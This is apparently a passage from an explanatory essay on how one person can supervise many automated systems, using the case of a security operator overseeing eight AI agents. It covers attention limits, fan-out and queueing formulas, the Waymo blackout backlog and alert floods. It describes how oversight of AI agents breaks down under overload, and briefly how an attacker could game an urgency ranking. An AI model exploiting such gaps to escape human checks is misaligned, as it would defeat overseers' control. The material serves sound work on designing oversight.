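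The same arithmetic limits how many screens an operator can watch. If an operator spends $d$ seconds on each of $n$ screens in turn, then $T = nd$, and doubling the number of screens doubles the wait. The operator can miss a short event entirely. If a security camera shows a theft for ten seconds and the operator glances at each monitor every $2n$ seconds, an operator with four monitors will always get at least one look at the theft. The chance falls to 56% with nine monitors and 31% with 16.

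In experiments, security-camera operators spotted a smaller share of staged incidents as monitors were added. The size of the drop depends on what the monitors show. Movement at the edge of vision can draw an operator to a camera they weren't watching, but this helps less on a busy street, where nearly every picture contains movement. A row of text that changes from "user" to "administrator" is almost impossible to notice at the edge of vision, so adding a screen may reduce detection more in a SOC than in a camera control room.

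### Looking without noticing

People often fail to notice a change even on a display they do look at, especially if it happened while they were looking away. Psychologists call this change blindness. People also greatly overestimate their ability to spot changes, as van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) point out in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*. An operator may sincerely believe they would have seen a change and may well be wrong.

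In the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues collected, pilots often missed unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. They missed 48% of the events that came as a first surprise and 29% of later ones, when something else had already gone wrong and they had some reason to be alert.

Nearly all of that improvement came from events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50% to 23%. For events on the instruments inside the cockpit, it stayed at 41%. An operator's displays are more like the instruments than the view outside, so one surprise early in a shift may not help the operator much in catching the next. The pooled studies being compared also differed in other ways, which makes the size of the difference uncertain but is less likely to explain the high miss rates.

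People miss some events because they focus on one display or problem for longer than they can safely ignore the others. This is called attentional tunnelling. In 1972 the crew of an airliner approaching Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light. They did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude or react when an altitude alert sounded, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades. Wickens and colleagues also found that pilots missed more events when the cockpit had an especially compelling display, such as a three-dimensional picture of the route ahead.

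On the night shift, the team chat is the compelling display, where eight agents post fluent accounts of what the intruder is doing. People also look at text for longer at a time than they look at a dial. In a study of radar operators, Moray recorded what they were looking at every second. If $p$ is the chance that a person is still looking at the same thing a second later, the average look lasts $1/(1-p)$ seconds. For a target on the radar screen, $p$ was 0.49, so the average look lasted about two seconds. For a board packed with written information, $p$ was 0.69, so it lasted more than three. The operators seldom looked at the board, but Moray thinks the amount of text and its poor legibility made each look longer.

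A 60-word finding from an agent takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, much longer than three seconds. An operator who reads one from each agent without a break spends two minutes on the chat, so $T$ for every other display is then at least two minutes, regardless of the value in the table. Shorter findings would help, and so would checking the other displays after reading each one.

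### Watching machines that are sometimes wrong

An operator's displays show the conclusions of automated systems, some of which make more mistakes than others, whereas the needle in a dial experiment is always right. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays at once. The automation was right 70% of the time on one display, 85% on another and 95% on a third. Each person worked under both low and high workload.

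The automation could fail by raising a false alarm or by missing an event and staying silent. Participants overlooked the misses about 2.5 times as often as the false alarms. A false alarm puts something on the screen to check, while a miss leaves the screen looking as it does when all is well, so in SEEV's terms it has no salience. On the night shift, the operator can question a finding that wrongly flags a laptop, but if the agent overlooks a compromised server, the operator has to think of checking that server without any prompt.

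Participants caught fewer failures under high workload. They also divided their looks about equally among the three displays, even though the 70% display failed six times as often as the 95% one and so needed much more attention. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as trust in the system as a whole rather than in each part. If operators treat a group of agents the same way, one reliable agent can lead them to trust an unreliable one too much. A team that knows which of its agents makes the most mistakes should probably mark that agent's findings on the display, because operators may not adjust their attention on their own.

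The equal division of looks is also hard to reconcile with Senders' straight line. One likely reason is that people can see how fast a needle moves, but they have to count mistakes over a long period to tell 85% reliability from 95%. Automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right, is a separate problem and would make the silent misses even harder to catch.

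### Long shifts with little to do

People detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In standard laboratory tasks, most of the decline occurs within the first half-hour. Those tasks usually involve one dull display and one kind of signal, so it was unclear whether the same would happen to someone who supervises several machines and switches between jobs.

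In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones that flew themselves, and had to respond to something about twice a minute. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked suspected enemy tanks in a photograph, and the student had 20 seconds to approve or reject the strike. Friendly tanks looked only slightly different. The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

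With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks stayed steady for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software. Performance on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, showed no comparable lasting decline. Students also left more requests unanswered after the first 45 minutes, although they rated their workload well below the middle of the scale.

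The decline came later than in the laboratory tasks, perhaps because the students had several things to do. The recovery at the end suggests that they had not simply run out of mental capacity. They could see on the map that the drones were nearly finished, and probably made a last effort. An operator on a night shift also knows when the shift ends and might recover in the same way, but an intrusion will probably come before then.

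The researchers had expected tired students to rely more on the software, but on the tanks, students agreed with it less as time went on, even when it was right 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice had become one more task, which tired students dropped. If that is right, an operator late in a shift may ignore an agent's good findings as well as accept bad ones.

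Boredom does not always worsen performance. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, ran long simulated missions in which people directed a network of unmanned vehicles with help from an automated planner. They had very little to do and were distracted most of the time, and their attention to the mission declined from hour to hour. Some did better and some did worse, but their performance was not necessarily worse than in an earlier study with a moderate workload.

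Hart found that people who kept their attention on the mission performed better, particularly at tracking targets. Some of the best concentrated hard throughout, while others switched back and forth and stayed engaged that way. People also made work for themselves and were busy for much more of the time than the mission required. The busier ones were better at finding and destroying targets, but they made it harder for the automation to track targets. Giving bored operators more to do may therefore keep them alert but make the system they supervise work somewhat less well.

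Having too little to do is still a hazard, because distraction is harmless only until something urgent happens. A task that makes the operator look at the evidence, such as checking one closed alert every 15 minutes, seems safer than an unrelated chore. It would also bring the operator back to displays that have long been quiet.

### Coming back after an interruption

Operators also lose track when something takes them away from the displays, such as answering a colleague or phoning the owner of the finance account. Van der Kleij and colleagues measured the effect of such breaks in an experiment where 22 students supervised a simulated computer that held a ship in position with thrusters (propellers). The students watched nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. At the end of each scenario an alarm sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to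 detaching the ship.

In half of the scenarios, the students spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated memory task. Without any help from the display, they chose correctly 80% of the time when they had watched throughout and 58% of the time after the interruption. Their correct answers took an average of 14.6 seconds without the interruption and 26.4 seconds with it. The percentages are rough because the students had learned the job that day and faced only three scenarios in each condition.

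Twelve seconds is longer than the seven seconds allowed for a prepared veto on the night shift, so an operator who has just put down the phone would miss a veto they could otherwise have handled comfortably.

Returning to an interrupted task takes time because the operator has to remember what they were trying to do and then find out what has changed. Memory of the goal fades while another task is active, so longer breaks tend to do more harm. Van der Kleij and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people took longer to resume when the level of automation was higher. Someone who has left the details to the automation has less to compare the new situation with. AI agents handle more of the details than a ship's positioning computer does, which suggests that their supervisors could take longer to resume.

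Some interruptions come with a little warning, such as a phone call the operator decides to make. Before dialling, they can write down what they were about to check and why. A note such as "Has the finance account touched the password store?" takes a few seconds to type and is much easier to return to than a half-remembered suspicion.

### What a better display can do

The identity display in the worked example was neglected partly because it was far away. Moving it next to the chat, 30 degrees from the centre, raises its share of looks from 11% to 16%. In a direct test of arrangement by Eisma and colleagues, students caught 53% of the crossings when the fastest dials were in the middle and 48% when they were in the corners. The slope of the line between dial speed and glance rate was also more than twice as steep with the fastest dials in the middle, so the students matched their looks to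 the dials' speeds much better.

With a single overview instead of many windows, the operator hardly has to turn at all. For the night shift, it could be a list of machines, with each one's latest login, alerts and network connections on the same row. But people can still miss information when it is all in one place. Some aircraft have a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the pilot's forward view. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of the unexpected events outside the window, compared with 27% for pilots without one. Those events were straight ahead, behind the data. An overview should therefore be sparse, with an empty space where rare events will stand out.

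Grouping by incident deals with a different problem, which is that one event can be spread across several displays. The finance account's session on the payments server may appear as a login on one display, a process on another and a connection on a third. The operator has to remember all three and realise that they belong together, and people can keep only about three changing items in mind. If the software groups them, the operator has only one item to remember. Moray makes a related point about industrial systems, whose parts are so closely linked that a person who understands the causes can infer one reading from another.

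The danger of grouping events by incident is that the software may put one in the wrong group. If it files the login on the password store under a different incident, an operator who follows only the payments incident may never see it. Operators should be able to easily open a chronological list of recent events without any groups. Grouping matters even more in an alarm flood, when alerts arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

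A display can keep a record of changes that happen while the operator is away. Van der Kleij and colleagues tested a simple version, an arrow that appeared beside any reading that had risen or fallen markedly and stayed there after the reading settled. Interrupted students reported a lower workload with the arrows and chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 58% without them. Their accuracy with the arrows was almost as high as that of students who had never looked away.

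The arrows improved speed much less. Interrupted students with arrows took 23.9 seconds, which was 2.5 seconds faster than without them but about nine seconds slower than students who had watched throughout. The evidence for even this gain is weak, because it is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that the arrows could not slow people down. Van der Kleij and colleagues attribute the remaining delay to the fact that the arrows showed what had changed but did not help people recall what they had been doing. An incident response log could do both by putting the operator's own last note at the top of the list of changes.

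The arrows did not help students who were not interrupted. They chose correctly 70% of the time with arrows and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance. It would make sense to show the log when an operator returns and keep it out of the way otherwise.

A sound can reach an operator who is looking at the wrong display, which no arrow or colour can do reliably, and it removes most of the delay before they next check the right one. But the ship experiment shows that a sound helps little after that. Every scenario ended with a loud alarm in a quiet room, which the students almost certainly noticed, yet those who were interrupted and had no arrows still chose wrongly 42% of the time. Drawing attention to a problem does not ensure good judgement. In another supervisory experiment, an alert about probable faults in automated plans sometimes changed people's decisions but did not make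 them better at rejecting the bad plans.

Moray warns that alarms are not always reliable, and that when several sound at once the operator has to work out which one matters. The crew over the Everglades missed an altitude alert while they were busy with something else. A team should therefore reserve sound for a few events that are rare, urgent and likely to appear where nobody is looking. On the night shift, a new login to the password store meets all three conditions, but another finding from one of the eight agents does not. If the chat window chimes for every message, the operator will soon learn to ignore the chime.

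## How many automated systems one person can supervise

The choice of eight agents in the night shift example was arbitrary. A manager staffing a real shift needs to know how many agents one operator can supervise, usually expressed as a ratio such as one operator to eight agents. Research on robots and drones offers a formula for that ratio, but it gives only an upper limit. During an incident, an operator may be able to manage far fewer agents.

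### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of automated systems that one operator can supervise at once. It depends on neglect time ($NT$), which is how long a system can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time ($IT$), which is how long the operator needs to restore performance to that level.

Each system runs alone for $NT$ and then needs the operator for $IT$, so it takes up $IT$ out of every $NT + IT$ of the operator's time. The number of systems that fit is

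$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

The 1 stands for the system the operator is helping now, and $NT/IT$ is the number of others the operator can help before the first one needs attention again.

Suppose each agent on the night shift needs the operator's help once every 10 minutes, for 45 seconds each time. The agent runs alone for the other 555 seconds, so fan-out is 600/45, or about 13, and supervising eight agents seems manageable.

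With 13 agents, however, the operator would be busy 97.5% of the time and could keep up only if requests arrived at even intervals. The formula also treats the systems as identical and independent. That assumption fits drones with separate targets better than eight agents investigating the same intruder.

Neglect time is also harder to measure for an AI agent than for a robot. A stuck robot stops moving, but an agent following a false lead keeps writing findings. It may ask for help long after the operator should have corrected it, or never. The time between an agent's requests can therefore be much longer than its true neglect time, and a fan-out calculated from those requests will be too high.

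The number also depends on what "supervise" means. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested military drone operators with years of experience. An operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 aircraft, but could direct the missions and sensors of only about three.

The display made a large difference to health monitoring. At first, five operators used a paper checklist and saw one aircraft's readings at a time. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and operators watching five could not imagine adding a sixth. A new display showed every aircraft at once and marked abnormal readings. The check then took two minutes, even with ten aircraft, and the operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. The same five people tried each version in turn, so practice may explain part of the gain.

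Finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average with the checklist, and the new display did not shorten that time. An operator may likewise see at a glance which of eight agents has stalled, but still need 15 minutes to check whether one agent's finding is true.

### Waiting for the operator

Fan-out assumes that help arrives as soon as a system needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A system may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one ($WTQ$). It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and does not realise that it needs help ($WTSA$, where SA stands for situation awareness). The revised formula is

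$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WTQ + WTSA} + 1$$

The time that the operator spends thinking about a problem, once they have turned to it, is already part of $IT$.

The formula counts the time a system spends waiting for the operator because the system performs badly until it gets help, even though the operator can help another system meanwhile. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many systems a person can control.

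They measured these waits with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees. Each person supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions to destroy targets, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The drones flew themselves. There were four versions of the display, with more automation in each, and three people used each version:

- **Manual.** A table listed each drone's targets and times.
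- **Passive.** A timeline showed the same information.
- **Active.** The timeline also marked periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested changes to the schedule.
- **Superactive.** The timeline made no suggestions, but the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they had turned to it. A drone in the queue waited 35 seconds, while a drone whose problem the operator had not noticed waited 264 seconds, even though the operator was not busy with any other task. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time on the easier mission and 72% on the harder one.

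Adding the waits reduced the estimated fan-out on the harder mission by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% for the superactive version, in which the software did the most. That version nearly removed the need for routine commands, but operators still failed to notice when a plan needed changing.

The active display did worst, although it was designed to prevent overload. Operators kept adjusting the schedule to remove future busy periods and lost track of what the drones were doing. The resulting problems piled up late in the mission. A display that forecasts workload can evidently give operators more to manage.

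The superactive display did best on several measures. But it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets by mistake, according to the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). The operators had 30 seconds to stop each of those strikes.

Only three people used each display, so the comparisons between displays are weak evidence. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is stronger, because it draws on all 12 people and held on both missions. It suggests that making it obvious which agent needs attention may help more than hiring a second operator to shorten the queue.

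### Utilisation and the queue

Utilisation is the fraction of an operator's time that requests and tasks take up. For $N$ systems it is

$$\rho = \frac{N \times IT}{NT + IT} = \frac{N}{FO}$$

Fan-out in its original form is therefore the number of systems at which utilisation reaches 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse above about 70% utilisation. Eight agents on the night shift put utilisation at 60%, so a 70% limit would allow nine.

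The 70% figure comes from simulations, so it is a rule of thumb. But simple arithmetic shows why trouble starts well before 100%. In the standard model of a queue with one server, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and vary randomly in length. If the average request takes $S$ seconds, the average wait before the operator turns to it is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho} \, S$$

At 60% utilisation and 45 seconds per request, the wait $W$ is 67.5 seconds. It rises to 2.3 times the time needed to handle a request at 70% utilisation, and to nine times at 90%. An operator at 90% looks only a little busier than one at 70%, but requests wait almost four times as long.

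An average wait of 68 seconds is too long for some decisions. In this model, on a calm night when the operator is free for 40% of the shift, 46% of requests still wait more than 30 seconds. A 30-second veto window would therefore expire almost half the time before the operator turned to the request.

The model assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are waiting, for instance by moving on to their next lead. If agents instead stop until they get an answer, the queue is shorter because a waiting agent sends nothing new. The table compares the two cases. Its utilisation column shows the work that agents would request if they never had to wait, which can exceed 1.

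| Agents | Each agent asks every | Utilisation | Average wait if agents carry on | Average wait if each agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 min | 0.3 | 19 s | 12 s |
| 8 | 10 min | 0.6 | 68 s | 37 s |
| 12 | 10 min | 0.9 | 6 min 45 s | 1 min 25 s |
| 8 | 3 min 20 s | 1.8 | no limit | 2 min 46 s |

With the waits included, the revised fan-out formula lowers the estimate from the original 13 agents to about seven, if the agents carry on working. The waits depend on the number of agents, so the limit does too. With eight agents, the formula gives a limit of 5.9, so eight is too many. With seven, it gives 6.9. If the operator also takes an average of one minute to notice each request, the estimate falls to about five.

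The operator also needs spare time to read an agent's evidence, look at quiet displays and think about the intruder's next move, but no agent requests these tasks. An operator with a utilisation of 0.6 has to fit them into the remaining 40% of their time, along with the time lost returning to interrupted work.

### When every agent asks at once

The last row of the table shows an incident in which each agent sends requests three times as often. The agents send 2.4 requests a minute, but the operator can answer only 1.3. If the agents keep working while they wait for answers, the queue grows for as long as the incident lasts. After 15 minutes, 16 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes. If each agent stops until its request is answered, the queue never exceeds eight requests, but each agent spends almost half its time waiting while the intruder continues.

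To keep up with the tripled rate, the operator would have to answer each request in less than 25 seconds. Requests probably take longer to answer during an incident, because the findings are less familiar and the consequences of a mistake are greater. An operator who answers that quickly may be approving requests without examining them.

Requests that arrive together can overwhelm an operator even if the hourly total does not change. When the stolen finance account opens sessions on several machines, the agents watching those machines are likely to report within seconds of each other. If all eight send requests at once, the first gets an answer immediately and the eighth waits five minutes and 15 seconds. The average wait is two minutes and 38 seconds, more than twice the wait in the ordinary queue.

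In calm conditions, agents need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests tend to be spread out over time. During an incident, one cause produces many requests at once. A ratio of agents to supervisors based on an average month is therefore a poor guide to how many agents one person can supervise during an incident. A team would do better to base the ratio on the number of requests in the busiest ten minutes of past incidents and drills.

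### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. A car also occasionally sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that the car's choice is safe, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains.

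Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused what Waymo called "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). The company said the spike created a backlog and in some cases delayed responses, which added to the congestion (Hoodline, 2025). Cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on.

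Waymo later told city officials that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per worker. That ratio may work well on an ordinary day, when most cars need no help. Sharing workers across several cities also evens out demand when requests are unrelated, but it helps much less when one event affects hundreds of cars.

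Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the workers' utilisation, because the published accounts do not give the number of requests or how long each took. The queue was also only part of the problem. CBS News reports that cars lost their mobile connection during the outage, and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer however many people are on duty. It counts 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, but doesn't separate cars that had lost contact from those waiting for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. Still, the backlog was probably real, because a company has little reason to invent one.

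The timing shows how long an overloaded team can keep going before it changes course. At 4 p.m. Waymo said it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, and at 6 p.m. the company paused the service, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

Waymo then reduced the number of requests. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo later announced a software update to make its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". By contrast, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

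Many trained backup staff would have to be available within minutes, which is expensive for a rare event. Having cars send fewer requests costs less, but it removes a human check in the unusual conditions where a car is most likely to be wrong. A security team has the same choice between adding staff and reducing requests. It could set a limit in advance, for example that agents on low-priority leads pause whenever more than three requests are waiting, so that the operator does not have to recognise the overload while dealing with it.

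### Developers with several coding agents

Software developers already supervise several AI agents at once, under calmer conditions. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly do this. Most worked with two to four sessions at a time, and eight usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, though one developer also described handing small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

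These numbers are well below what the original fan-out formula gives for an agent that can work alone for ten minutes. One developer who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", as expected when utilisation is near 100%. Others found that an agent had been waiting for an answer they did not know it needed. Developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so agents waited unnoticed, as in the drone experiment.

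Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps a developer plan which tasks can run in parallel, records each agent's work and shows on one dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes for six coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for another six without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute. The average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3, and 14 developers finished all six tasks, compared with eight without the tool.

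The developers did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. With only 16 participants, the study may have missed a modest improvement. But the participants did report clear gains in efficiency and in understanding how the tasks depended on each other, so the lack of a similar gain in control or redirection is informative. A dashboard can help a person keep more agents busy without making it easier to tell whether the agents' work is right. A manager who sees only the higher output could easily conclude that each operator can take on another agent.

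Even the higher output might shrink in ordinary work, because the developers in the experiment did not have to review or merge the code. During an incident, such checking takes most of the operator's time.

Waiting can also do more harm in an emergency than in coding. An agent that waits for permission to isolate a server may give the intruder time to copy the server's contents, while a coding agent that waits loses only time. The developers also knew their six tasks at the start, and nobody was trying to mislead them or their agents. In the interviews, 11 of the 14 divided the work so that no two agents touched the same output, and one had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Agents that investigate one stolen account can't avoid overlapping, since they all follow the same intruder.

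The study therefore gives a rough ceiling for security work. If experienced developers choose about three agents when mistakes are easy to undo, a team should want strong evidence from its own drills before it assigns eight agents to one operator during an attack.

### Telling the operator where to look next

If unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, software could direct the operator to the system that needs attention. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), using simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. An operator had eight minutes to collect up to 22 objects and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end.

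In a first experiment, 16 people each worked with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six. With eight, people could have left two robots idle and scored as well as they did with six, but only three did. The rest tended to send too many robots in and could not get them all out in time. People who are given more agents than they can handle may use them all anyway, so operators should probably not be relied on to limit the number themselves.

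Crandall and colleagues used the recorded times from this experiment to build a computer model of the task. They used it to search for the best order in which to help the robots, based on what each robot needed and how much time was left. According to the model, operators with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed this order.

Twelve new people tried three versions of the display. In the first, they chose each robot themselves. In the second, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, the software chose a robot when they pressed a "Next" button. Scores did not differ significantly between versions, though the average was lowest when the software chose.

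One reason was that each interaction took 1.6 seconds longer when the software chose the robot than when people chose for themselves. A person who is sent to a robot has to find out why it needs help, which a person who picked it would already know. The model was built on the assumption that a different order would not change how long each interaction took. Its predictions had also failed because a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one task from 20 seconds to 15 and raised scores.

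If a mouse wheel can disrupt such a model, an update to an AI agent probably can too. A ranking of agents by urgency could be out of date within weeks, and an attacker who learned how the ranking worked could try to keep the most important request near the bottom.

Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators without dictating to them. Eight of the 12 people liked the recommendations best, and several said the highlights drew their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed. Eight liked the "Next" button least, even though people reported a lower workload with it. The experiment did not show that guidance raised scores, although with 12 people a small benefit could have gone undetected. The case for guidance therefore rests on people's preference for it and their freedom to ignore bad advice.

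For the night shift, this favours a list that highlights two or three requests and gives the reason for each, such as "payments server, 40 seconds left". Giving the reason might save some of the time operators lost when the software sent them to a robot without explanation. The operator should still be able to open any request, because they may know something the ranking leaves out, such as a phone call from the finance team.

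### Automation that responds to overload

Adaptive automation adjusts how much work the software does as the operator's situation changes. It could take over routine tasks when requests pile up and return them to the operator when the load falls. The trigger might be an event, a drop in the operator's performance, a bodily signal such as eye movement, or a combination of these.

Reviews of this work report mixed results. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues cite studies that found benefits in aviation, air traffic management and industrial process control, but warn that the choice of trigger can change performance dramatically. Porat and colleagues describe one study in which automation tuned to the individual operator had more potential than automation based on group averages. They also describe an experiment with unmanned vehicles in which frequent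 automated replanning increased the operators' workload and worsened the whole system's performance.

Handing tasks to software when the operator is overloaded gives it authority just when the operator has the least attention to spare for checking it. When the load falls, the operator takes back tasks whose recent history they have not followed. It seems safest to start with tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as keeping the incident log or pausing an agent on a minor lead. Letting the software make the decision about the payments server because the operator is busy would remove the person from the decision where they are most needed.

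In 2013, Gartenberg and colleagues tested a milder form, in which the software warns operators when it predicts they will miss something but never takes over the task. Students supervised five simulated drones and had to steer them around hazards. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and twice a second a model estimated whether they would overlook a drone heading for a hazard. When the model predicted that they would, the hazard flashed.

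In the first experiment, with 22 students, the drones were damaged an average of 1.9 times when the correct hazard flashed and 4.0 times when a random one did. The experiment had no condition without flashes, so the difference may reflect harm from misleading warnings as much as benefit from accurate ones. Gartenberg and colleagues do cite an earlier test in which the eye-movement model reduced errors by more than 50%.

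The second experiment, with 45 students, compared the eye-movement model with a much simpler rule that made a hazard flash as soon as a drone's path crossed it. On average, the simple warning came 41 seconds before the drone could reach the hazard, and the eye-movement warning came 27 seconds before. Damage did not differ significantly, at 2.7 cases with the simple rule and 3.8 with the model. A security team therefore has little reason to buy eye trackers before trying a simple early warning.

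The timing of the warning did change the kind of mistake people made. After an early warning, students more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and failed to come back in time. After a late one, they acted faster once they had looked, but there was some evidence that they were more likely to miss the warning altogether. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that two warnings might work better than one. On the night shift, a request could light up when it arrives and flash halfway to its deadline if the operator has not dealt with it.

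## Alert floods and AI triage

A wrong warning may do harm just by drawing attention, as the random flashes in the drone experiment suggested. Most warnings that security operators receive are wrong, even with good detectors, because attacks are so rare among the events the detectors examine.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events a day, 10 of which belong to an attack. It flags 99% of the attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.9 alerts for the attack events and 99.9 for the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 110 alerts are real.

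In general, let $p$ be the share of events that are real, $r$ the share of real events that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of harmless events that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Harmless events outnumber attacks 999 to one in this example, so $f$ matters far more than $r$. A detector that caught every attack would raise the share of real alerts only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 16.5%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in a thousand.

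People who hear that a detector is 99% accurate tend to expect 99% of its alerts to be right. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy, and the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed how badly it misleads people about intrusion detection. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst there who opened 50 alerts per shift would see a real attack alert about once every 200 shifts, or roughly once in a working year.

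The security vendor Vectra AI gives a milder figure. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites its 2023 report, in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false positives. The two sources probably count different things. For example, an alert about a banned program on an employee's laptop can be correct but unrelated to an attack.

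### When ignoring alerts makes sense

Suppose the night-shift operator gets 40 alerts a night about logins from new locations, each takes ten minutes to check, and one in 2,000 is a real attack. Checking them all would take almost seven hours of every shift and find one attack every 50 nights on average. An operator who closes them unread is right 99.95% of the time and can spend those hours on better leads. Conklin and colleagues cite research on SOC analysts who rationally learned to ignore the kinds of alert that harmless local behaviour explained.

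An operator who can't check every alert does best to start with those where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. This means checking alerts in descending order of $qH/c$, where $q$ is the probability that an alert is real, $H$ is the harm from missing it if it is real, and $c$ is the number of minutes the check takes. The login alerts come near the bottom because their $q$ is so small.

Even when an operator is right to skip the login alerts, the organisation may be wrong to leave them unchecked, because it can pay for more hours of work. Finding one real attack among these alerts takes 333 hours, or about 33,000 dollars at an assumed cost of 100 dollars an hour. Ndichu and colleagues quote IBM's figure of 4.88 million dollars for the average cost of a data breach in 2024. At those costs, paying someone to check the login alerts is worthwhile if more than about one in 150 of the missed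 attacks would become a breach of average size.

An operator who misses the rare real alert loses the earliest warning and has to wait for the intruder to do something else suspicious. If the first sign of the stolen finance account is a login from a new city, the next may be a session on the file server 20 minutes later, when most of the average breakout time has passed.

The habit is also hard to unlearn. Closing a real alert feels the same as closing a false one, and if the intruder stays hidden, the operator counts the alert as another false alarm. Ndichu and colleagues describe teams that suppress whole groups of alerts, read only those marked severe, or rely on the severity score their tools assign. A skilled intruder can exploit each of these shortcuts, for example by triggering only the kinds of alerts the team is known to ignore.

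Hospitals have the same problem. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Staff who had heard many false alarms took longer to respond to real events.

### Alarm floods

Refineries and chemical plants faced this problem long before SOCs did, and their engineers defined it numerically. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, gives this definition and draws on the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. Because the two thresholds differ, a rate hovering around ten does not start a new flood every few minutes.

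The target for normal operation is about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. An average of more than two alarms every ten minutes counts as poor. The alarm system should be in flood for less than 1% of the time, which is about seven minutes of a 12-hour shift.

These limits apply only loosely to a SOC, because a refinery alarm by definition requires action, while many security alerts need only a quick look. The IChemE Safety Centre itself advises other industries to adjust the numbers. Still, Vectra's average of 4,484 alerts a day comes to about 31 every ten minutes. If they arrived evenly and three people shared them, each person would face a constant alert flood.

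The IChemE Safety Centre points out that an alarm system is most useful when something goes wrong, which is also when most alarm systems fail. During an alarm flood, operators know there is a problem but may give up on the alarms and look for its cause another way.

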